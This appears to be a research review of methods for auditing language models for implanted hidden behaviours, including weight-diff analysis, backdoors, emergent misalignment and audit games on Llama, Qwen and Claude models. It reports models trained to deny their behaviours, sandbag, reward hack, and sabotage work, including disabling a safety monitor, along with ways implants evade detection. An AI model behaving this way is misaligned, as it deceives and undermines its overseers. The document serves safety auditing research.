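Slocum and colleagues tried rank-1 adapters because such small changes might be easier to interpret. The adapters worked after ten passes through the documents, which shows that a single direction per matrix can hold a detailed false account if training goes on long enough.

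This is good evidence that low rank is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the fact sits in one place. A rank-1 adapter on every large matrix of Llama 3.3 70B would still alter 560 matrices across 80 layers and contain about 13 million numbers. It also doesn't show that training without a rank limit would produce such a simple change. The researchers measured how well these models held the facts, not how easily an auditor could find them.

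### Keeping only the strongest direction

If most of an implant lies in the strongest direction of each matrix, an auditor could keep only that direction and see what the model does. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 56 AuditBench models in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on what appears to be the same project, gives the details.

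The researchers reduced every matrix in each model's adapter to its strongest term and added the result back to the original model. They then asked the resulting model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it might normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Over nine repetitions, at least one guess was right in 85–98% of cases for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but in only 18–38% for models trained on example conversations.

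One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full adapter, it replied blandly that it sometimes hedged too much, but with the rank-1 version it suggested that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The post's explanation is that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the later training not to confess. In one adapter for a 14B Qwen, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, which fits this idea. But there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly, and the post acknowledges that the explanation is unverified. One could test it by keeping only the second direction and checking whether the model denies the behaviour but no longer shows it.

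The gap between the document-trained and conversation-trained models may have little to do with where the implant sits. Before any training not to confess, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. Perfectly removing the training not to confess would only restore those rates, so a method that relies on confessions was bound to do worse on the conversation-trained models. Their adapters also had somewhat higher stable ranks, so both explanations could be partly right.

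Access to the weights may not be necessary. Naphade and colleagues report that amplifying the differences between two models' outputs as they generate text worked about as well.

The model with 52 habits that exploit its scoring system shows the clearest limit. Its adapter had much higher stable ranks. The investigator identified none of the habits at rank 1 and three, out of a possible ten, at ranks 2 and 3. It suspected that scoring systems were involved only at rank 3. The low rank of the AuditBench changes may therefore reflect how little those models were taught. A frontier model learns thousands of things in its later training, so one unwanted behaviour is unlikely to dominate the change in its weights.

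All 56 models also use adapters, which force the change to have low rank. There is some evidence that strong directions matter without that restriction. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* describes a test on 13 models, some of them fully fine-tuned, that had backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on). The monitor took the strongest directions from each model and flagged activations that lined up unusually well or badly with them. In nine of the models, it caught the first use of the backdoor every time, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs. In the other four, the detection rate went as low as 44%. The monitor can only catch a backdoor that someone triggers, so it would not help an auditor who never came across the trigger.

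### Why editing one association at a time fails

Some researchers try to choose the location in advance with targeted editing methods, which look for the components that store a particular fact and rewrite only those. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a leading method of this kind, on the same facts that they implanted with documents.

AlphaEdit treats a parameter matrix as a lookup table. To change a model's belief about the temperature for baking a cake, it takes the activation at the last token of the subject ("cake baking") as the key and links it to a new value ("450°F"). The researchers broke each false account into single-sentence claims, had a language model put these into the required form, and applied all the edits. The edited models often picked up one aspect of the account but never formed a coherent belief. Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim did not consistently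 improve the results.

The format of the edits is part of the problem. An edit such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the Kansas story. Adding the missing context changes the key, because the activation at the subject's last token also carries information about all the words before it. The edit then attaches the new value to the whole phrase rather than to the amendment.

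An implanted fact does not need a large change to the weights, since rank-1 adapters succeeded. The adapters differed from AlphaEdit in that training could find a suitable direction in every matrix and correct it using thousands of varied documents, whereas AlphaEdit had to write each association in the location its theory predicted.

### The same whales in different matrices

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) provides the best evidence on layers. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors, such as mentioning whales when the prompt contains a certain code, and compared ways of finding them with access to the original model.

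Each of the model's 32 layers has some matrices that read from a running store of activations shared across layers, and two that write to it. The researchers took the four strongest output directions from the change in each writing matrix. They translated these into words with a "J++-lens", which estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final output. They had chosen target words for each backdoor, such as "whale" and "ocean", and checked how high the best of these ranked among 72,558 words.

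When the researchers combined the layers, a target word ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 12 implanted models, counting versions trained in different ways. Target words also ranked high in many individual layers. For every model, a target word was in the top nine in at least half of the 24 layers scored. The researchers left out the first eight layers because the translation works poorly there, so the results can't show whether those layers hold less of the implant.

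They then tried to hide the whale backdoor. They trained one version not to give whale words noticeable probability in ordinary answers. In another, they shuffled and rescaled the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. In the last, they trained only the reading matrices. The table shows the best rank any target word reached, where 1 is the most conspicuous.

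| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed | Units shuffled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, same lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The model trained only in its reading matrices brought up whales about as reliably as the others, so the same behaviour can sit in different matrices, depending on which ones the researchers allow to change. A more basic difficulty is that a location in the weights depends partly on how those weights happen to be arranged. The shuffled model behaved as before even though its weights had changed throughout.

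These tests were easier than most audits because between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. The researchers warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mainly reflect the legitimate training. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For the adapter-trained backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, words about refusal ranked just as high in the control. The method had therefore detected an effect of training on refusals that occurs even without a backdoor.

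*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) describes an adapter, trained on many labelled weight changes, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own modifications. Like the introspection adapters, it can reveal what the model learned without showing where in the weights the change is.

### Relearning a behaviour with a few random parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a suspect model has a hidden behaviour, such as flattery, by briefly training it on blatant examples while updating only a random fraction of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't. To account for behaviours that are hard to learn, they divide the model's score by the score it reaches when all its trainable parameters are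 updated.

In the first experiment, five versions of Qwen3 8B each misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody reviews their answers. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished these models from controls for all five behaviours, while ten other ways of drawing out the behaviour, such as writing the start of the answer for the model, did not. Training a small share of the parameters also distinguished seven conversation-trained AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, most clearly when the share was 10–20% of a rank-16 adapter, or less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. The training examples in the AuditBench tests only resembled the hidden behaviour. For example, those used on a model sceptical of AI regulation were arguments for releasing frontier models quickly.

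The method also worked on faults that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of its full score for this behaviour. It reached 0% for lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model.

The method needs the right fraction of parameters, because with too few no model learns anything and with too many every model learns the behaviour. One of the five behaviours, stopping partway through a list of tasks, was hard to learn even for the model that already had it. When the researchers dropped the controls and compared the five models with one another, the method worked for only four of them. An auditor also needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, and won't learn from the method what triggers it. The researchers give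 no rates of false alarms or misses, and they didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

These results suggest that many different small adjustments can connect a hidden behaviour the model already has to ordinary prompts. The parameters were chosen at random, and if the behaviour depended on a few particular parameters, a random 5% would miss most of them. The results therefore tell us little about where the behaviour is stored, or whether it occupies only a small part of the model.

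### A smaller share of a larger model

At a fixed rank, an adapter makes up a smaller share of a larger model. These are the totals for a rank-64 adapter on every large matrix in the layers of three Llama models, worked out from their published dimensions:

| Model | Adapter parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45 million | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 168 million | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 828 million | 1.2% |

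The implant need not be harder to find in the 70B model than in the 1B model if the auditor has the exact original, even though its share of the larger model is only a third as large. Subtracting the original weights leaves only the adapter's contribution, BA, whatever the model's size. BA has rank 64 or less in both models, and the SVD recovers its strongest directions equally well. The larger model has 560 matrices to check instead of 112, but this takes only a little more computing.

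Without the original weights W, the auditor has to find the implant BA inside W + BA, and the implant's size relative to W could matter a great deal. Subtracting an earlier version of the model helps only partly, because the difference also includes everything else the model has learned since. How well the implant stands out then depends on how much other training there was, which doesn't necessarily increase with the number of parameters.

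Larger models might also need simpler changes. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured the "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning, the smallest number of adjustable values that gets most of the benefit when a fixed random rule spreads them across the whole model. For one language model learning to recognise paraphrases, adjusting 200 values was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and larger models tended to need fewer. If this holds for implants, the change in a larger model could be concentrated in fewer directions, which would make it easier to read by comparing the model with the original. But the study used classification tasks and much smaller models, and training a rank-64 adapter won't necessarily produce the simplest change that works.

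None of the studies of implants described here measures location across several sizes of one model family. The fractions that worked best for Kane and colleagues were mostly 3–10% at 8B, 10–20% at 14B and 15–25% for one behaviour of a 27B Gemma. This increase may not be due to model size, because the behaviours, training examples and model families also differed. When the researchers compared the same Gemma behaviour with unrelated ones, 5% was enough.

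## How far an implant spreads into other behaviour

Even a very small change to a model's weights can affect behaviour unrelated to the insertion data. Generalization here means any effect on tasks that the data never mentioned, and it can happen in three ways.

A model can reason from an implanted fact. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F and a user asks for smart-oven software, it may write that temperature into the code. A narrow trait can also broaden, as when a model trained only to write insecure code starts advising people to hurt themselves. An implanted topic can also leak into unrelated answers, as the ALS drug did in the novel. Leakage happens because the topic has become more salient to the model, and it requires neither reasoning nor a change in the model's character.

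These forms of spread give an auditor different evidence. Leakage points to the subject of the training. A broad trait shows that something is wrong but not where it came from. An answer that follows from a false fact may look ordinary.

### Smart ovens and bakery budgets

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways, mostly on a 70B Llama. They gave the model downstream tasks, which are practical work that depends on the fact, such as programming a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. They tested causal implications by asking about a consequence without mentioning the fact, for example which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough numerical estimates that depend on the fact even less directly, such as what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, which depends on how long they last and therefore on how hot they run.

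Models usually applied the implanted false fact in all three tests, though less reliably when it was egregious. Some effects extended to loosely related questions. For example, belief in the cubic law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

These scores probably overstate how often an auditor would see a difference, because the researchers discarded ambiguous answers, as they did in the open-ended belief test. Here, those would include any bakery budget that didn't depend on oven temperature. Stating the false account in the original model's instructions also produced high scores, so this kind of spread doesn't require a firmly held belief.

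Varying the training documents matters much more for generality than for direct questions, as the results from models trained on paraphrases showed. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from a wider range of prompts, generality scores rose greatly. Two implanted models can therefore give answers about oven temperatures that fit the implanted fact equally well, even though only one of them would allow for worn-out ovens in a budget.

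### Facts that change what a model says but not what it does

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from ICML 2026, reports much less spread. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but did not affect answers to more distant questions or behaviour in downstream tasks. Training on conversations that stated liberal or conservative views did affect a downstream task, a test of gender bias, although the shift was weaker for questions further from the training topics.

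The type of fact may explain the difference. Oven software needs a temperature, and the implanted fact supplies one. Documents about the gig economy don't supply anything most tasks need, so they would change behaviour only if the model also drew a conclusion about how it should act.

The amount of data per fact probably matters too. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models learned facts much better from questions and answers than from encyclopedia-style articles. They were poor at multi-step reasoning with those facts, even when they could state them when asked directly. But these experiments focused on training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, some covering thousands of facts, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens for one fact. Zhao and colleagues expect different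 trends with much more data. A researcher who cuts the insertion data to make an implant less conspicuous may therefore also stop it from spreading.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a direct trade-off between hiding a fact and getting a model to act on it. They implanted beliefs about what a grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training, rewards in code. In early experiments, the models stated these beliefs when asked but often didn't use them while coding. The researchers therefore left out the tag and the web text, which Slocum and colleagues had added to make implanted facts less salient. Even then, models seldom recalled the facts on some tasks.

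Slocum and colleagues got good results with both precautions in place, but a request for a cake recipe is itself a cue to recall facts about baking. An ordinary coding task may contain no cue to recall the grader's preferences, so the implanted fact about them has to be salient enough for the model to recall it without one.

When salience was raised, implanted facts strongly affected what models did. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a late checkpoint from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish its task, the first copy broke it in 87% of cases and the second in 9%. For copies of an earlier checkpoint from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so how much a fact affects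 behaviour also depends on what the model is already inclined to do with it.

Training two copies on opposite facts also helps to separate reasoning from leakage. Both copies of the earlier checkpoint broke promises less often than the model had before training on any documents. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made it more salient, whether or not the documents described the grader as favouring it. Leakage like this should move both copies in the same direction, so the gap between them is better evidence that the model is using the fact than either copy's change alone.

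### Neighbouring beliefs at 3B and 8B

The size series by Slocum and colleagues covers only direct tests of belief, so it can't show whether facts spread further in larger models. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, compares Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a small scale. The author implanted the baking advice, an invented dwarf planet, and a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. A truth probe then scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each implant, 20 of these statements would be more likely if the implanted fact were true, such as that schools had updated their science curricula after the planet's discovery.

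| Implant | Model | Score of the implanted fact | Average change in related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | 0.27 to 0.80 | +0.27 |
| Baking advice | 8B | 0.09 to 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 to 0.99 | +0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 to 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 to 0.89 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 to 0.94 | +0.16 |

The author concludes that changes in the 8B model are more specific to the implanted fact than changes in the 3B model. But for the baking advice, the 8B model's score for the fact reached only 0.47, so there may have been less to spread. For the other two implants, the models ended with similar scores for the fact, and related statements moved further in the 3B model for one implant and in the 8B model for the other.

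The 3B model's scores also changed for unrelated statements, which reasoning from the implanted fact can't explain. The probe is a doubtful measure of belief, because it gave the invented planet a score of 0.94 in the 3B model before any implanting. By one measure, the 8B model changed more. The gap between its average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank by 0.15, compared with 0.08 in the 3B model. This may have little to do with false facts, because training the 8B model on ordinary maths problems shrank the gap by 0.13. The experiment is too small and too noisy to show whether implants spread more or less as models grow.

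### From insecure code to violent advice

There is much more evidence on traits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with many kinds of bad advice, and Turner and colleagues found it across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts on other subjects.

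Researchers disagree about why an implant spreads into other behaviour. Some think the original model can already imitate a malicious character, and that training on bad examples makes this character more prominent. Others attribute the spread to the intentions that the data implies, or to the training process itself.

The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly with the questions asked. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and classed 7.5% of its answers to the same eight questions as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

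### Emergent misalignment by size and family

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The effect is the difference between the insecure version's average score and the control's.

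Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 sets of bad examples. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models start with different rates of bad behaviour, so the researchers measured how much of the remaining room each model used up:

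shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaves in 20% of answers before training and 40% afterwards has a shift of 0.25. The table shows the results of both studies for models with ordinary chat training. The insecure-code results are averages of two training runs.

| Family | Insecure code: points lost out of 10 | Thirteen training sets: average shift |
|---|---|---|
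| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.0; 30B: 0.3; 235B: 1.1 | 8B: 0.24; 32B: 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 0.2; 70B: 0.0 | 70B: 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 | Not tested | 4B: 0.22; 12B: 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: −1.0; 120B: 0.2 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B: 3.7 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3 | Not tested | 14B: 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 | Not tested | 31B: 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8 | Not tested | 27B: 0.00 |

Among the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only the 235B Qwen and the 671B DeepSeek became clearly misaligned in both runs. Across all their models, including GPT-4o (estimated at 200B), the correlation between size and effect was 0.67. They warn that the largest models may account for most of this correlation, and that size and family are hard to separate with so few models. A Llama 3.1 70B without chat training lost an average of 1.5 points, while the chat-trained Llama 3.3 70B lost none, so training may matter as much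 as size.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and how far an implant spreads. In their two comparisons within a model family, the spread stayed level or fell slightly as size increased. Two of the extreme values may also have causes other than size. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. In Qwen3.8, the adapter left the mechanism that combines information across tokens unchanged in 48 of 64 layers, which may have limited the effect of training.

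The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Domingues and colleagues tested models only up to 70B, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200B. Emergent misalignment may differ between model families but depend little on size up to about 70B, then become stronger in the largest models. Only a handful of models provide evidence for that increase.

The effect also depends on the type of training data. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned, including the smallest, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Many of their test sentences concern harm and safety, which overlap with dangerous medical advice, so part of this result may be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread. They also cite two other studies of model size. Chua and colleagues found that after training on bad medical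 advice, Qwen3 32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for the 8B version. Dickson and colleagues studied models from 1B to 32B and found that larger ones tended to be less misaligned, though this may have been due to chance.

Another route to misalignment shows a steadier trend with model size. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B were trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful requests, generated with a fixed cue added to the prompt. Compliance with harmful requests increased more in each larger model, and by about 65% in the 32B model. But the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. The result also shows little spread into other behaviour, because the training and the measured compliance both involved harmful requests.

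### Spread that comes after the skill

How well a model learns its training data is a confound here too, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that models usually became more misaligned as they got better at predicting that data.

Matching models on the trained skill might not solve this, because spread can continue after a model has mastered the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. Its alignment fell sharply over the remaining steps. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the skill before the misalignment appeared. Two models could therefore write equally insecure code even though only the one trained longer had become broadly misaligned.

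This could make size appear to matter, since a model that learns the skill sooner spends more of a fixed training run past that point. The evidence is mixed. The chat-trained DeepSeek became misaligned very early, but the same-size version without chat training took until nearly the end of training. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier in learning, and the researchers couldn't separate it from the skill by stopping training sooner.

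An implanted behaviour can also spread further than ordinary questions reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein took copies whose training they had stopped before misalignment appeared and instructed them to be malicious, evil or careless about security. The 235B Qwen copy gave misaligned answers in 43–48% of cases, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code control. Stopping early worked better in DeepSeek. Auditors may therefore find more of the spread by trying hostile instructions, but they need a control model to distinguish this spread from the damage that any fine-tuning can cause.

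### More places to look, fewer contradictions to find

Wider spread should help an auditor because the fault turns up in more conversations. If a share p of answers shows it, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, the rate Schreiber and Goldstein measured for GPT-4o, an auditor who reads 20 answers has a 79% chance of seeing at least one. At the control's rate of 0.2%, the chance is 4%. An auditor's own questions would probably draw out fewer misaligned answers than eight questions selected for being revealing. A violent answer also wouldn't suggest that someone had trained the model on insecure code, so spread makes it easier to notice that a model has a fault than to identify what researchers implanted.

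An auditor can also miss the spread by testing the wrong behaviours. On those same eight questions, Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 after training on insecure code and after training on wrong maths answers. Their wider tests showed more discrimination after the insecure code training and more deception after the maths training. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

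For facts, better integration can make an implant harder to notice, because it leaves fewer contradictions. Models implanted with a cubic law of gravity used it on physics problems but rejected it when asked to examine it directly, an inconsistency an auditor could catch. With more plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues' models typically couldn't find the falsehood even when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In debates, these models often tried to persuade the other model, citing supporting details from the universe context. Højmark and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs.

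A model can answer consistently and still behave differently after further training than its answers suggest. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as acceptable, aiming to keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The models described reward hacking favourably, but became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. They found that documents could predictably steer later learning by adding new associations, but did not easily override existing ones, such as the link between cheating and being bad. An auditor who only asked such a model about its beliefs would miss the older link.

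Researchers have measured how often misaligned traits spread in models of different sizes, and how well implanted facts withstand scrutiny at 70B parameters. None of these studies tested whether auditors find an implant more easily when it spreads widely than when the same implant is narrowly confined. Wider spread probably helps auditors more with traits such as broad misalignment than with plausible false facts, because it gives them more chances to notice a fault. An auditor who doesn't already know the truth may gain little from seeing a false fact applied consistently in more places.

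## Whether mid-size test models understate or overstate the difficulty of frontier audits

None of the audits described here compares how often auditors find the same implant in a mid-size model and in a frontier model, so the answer has to be inferred from what full audits have achieved and from how test models differ from the models that most need auditing. Today's test models probably understate the difficulty for auditors outside the company that built the model, but it is less clear whether they understate or overstate it for the company itself. In both cases, size seems to matter less than how the model acquired the fault.

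### Teams against a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of a blind auditing game on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. One group of researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated systems that rate its answers during training, even where those systems reward the wrong thing. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the model itself and a sample of its training data, much as a developer would before a release, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not identify the objective.

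Only one team worked without the weights and data, so its failure may be partly due to its own choices. The training data may have contributed a good deal to the three successes, because a team that can search the documents for anything odd may find the text used to plant the fault without learning much from the model. Searching the data is a reasonable way to audit, but it works only if the fault came from text that looks odd.

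Other researchers later repeated the recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, which produced the model with 52 habits that exploit its scoring system. The tests of that model described earlier used automated tools, not teams of people with access to the training data, so their weaker results can't show whether the objective is harder to find in Llama than in Haiku.

Auditors did much worse in a game on sandbagging that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. They classified only one of five models correctly. The models' answers alone weren't enough to expose the ones that were underperforming on purpose, because a model that deliberately fails a maths question gives the same wrong answer as one that can't do the maths. The two games used different models, tools and faults, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these.

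### The same 70B model with different training

AuditBench, with its automated investigator in place of human teams, varies the training while keeping the original model the same.

To train their models not to confess, Sheshadri and colleagues first had an automated questioner try to get an admission through direct questions, role-play and tricks. Whenever it succeeded, another language model rewrote the answer to remove the admission. The researchers then trained half of the implanted models to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The training for both groups included further examples of the hidden behaviour so that the models wouldn't lose it.

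KTO worked better. In their blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates after KTO of about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for conversation-trained ones, both far below the rates before this training.

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that had learned by imitation not to confess, but in only 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models that had been through KTO. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours and 70 billion parameters. In the harder group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

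Which tool works best also depends on the training recipe. The most successful tool has the target model continue raw text. On document-trained models, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs when the models had learned by imitation and in 82.6% after KTO. Teaching these models not to confess barely affected the tool because they learned to do so only as chat assistants, and still continued raw text in the style of their training documents. On conversation-trained models, the tool's advantage was modest and mostly disappeared after KTO.

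Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. A tool can lower the success rate by giving the investigator false leads. For example, one tool adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make its answers more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the overall success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

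In other cases the investigator had good evidence but missed its meaning. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. A tool that breaks activations into features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have made the connection.

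Some behaviours are also far easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

The benchmark can't show how model size affects any of this. Sheshadri and colleagues put the same behaviours into Qwen3 14B with the same data, but for those models they report only how strongly the behaviours appear and how often the models confess, not how often an investigator finds the behaviours.

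### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic's larger models are a better stand-in for frontier models than a 70B Llama, although their sizes are unknown. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, then tested whether the company's usual audit would catch them.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage real internal tasks and recorded what it did. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained the saboteurs on what was left. They also trained one saboteur on synthetic documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The resulting models sometimes deleted data or broke working code. During the audit, one was given a safety monitor that kept crashing, and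 its supposed fix made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers didn't train the models to hide any of this.

An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting scenarios. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two harmless models. He classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence for the saboteurs. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but comes from only five models.

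The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Without him, the agent would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall report left out the evidence on two of the models, whose average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. If a model commits sabotage in one test conversation in 1,000, a set of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of containing at least one example, but the average over the whole set will hardly change.

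This game was in some ways harder than a real audit, because the harmless models behaved worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as that model, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three sabotaging models. The game was easier in other ways, because the sabotage was blatant and also appeared in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes this exercise and several others.

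| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trained in a hidden objective and made it hard to discover | Human teams found it |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Instructed the model to show one of ten odd behaviours | Automated audit found 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trained four subtly misaligned versions with realistic variants of the normal process | Automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their baselines |
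| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained three overt saboteurs | Researcher and agent found all three |
| Model not named | Trained in sabotage that appears only in particular circumstances | Audit missed it |

The table doesn't establish a trend with size because the models also differ in how they were set up. The 3.5 Sonnet models were following instructions and had no implant. Haiku, one of the smaller models, was the only one that researchers worked extensively to make hard to audit.

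The miss came in the most recent exercise as of April 2026. The model added bugs and flaws to code, but only in certain circumstances. The researchers hadn't trained it to deny or disguise this behaviour. Anthropic says that its separate monitoring of models in use does detect the sabotage, and that its checks on training data flag the examples that taught it. The audit failed because it never recreated the circumstances that trigger the sabotage, which could happen with a model of any size.

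### Why real faults may be harder to find

The argument that test models make audits look too easy has four premises:

1. Auditors find implants largely through signs that narrow training leaves behind.
2. Real faults arise in broad training, which leaves few such signs.
3. An auditor looking for a real fault usually has no clean original to compare the model with.
4. More capable models conceal faults better, or notice that someone is testing them.

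AuditBench supports the premise about narrow training even for tools that never look at activations. One of its models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained so many of them. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. If a fault came from ordinary training, the data might not contain so many users who point to it.

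But auditors can also succeed without signs of narrow training, which matter most for faults that rarely show. The investigator recognised flattery and self-promotion from ordinary conversation, and the researcher who caught the Claude saboteurs did so mostly by reading what they had done.

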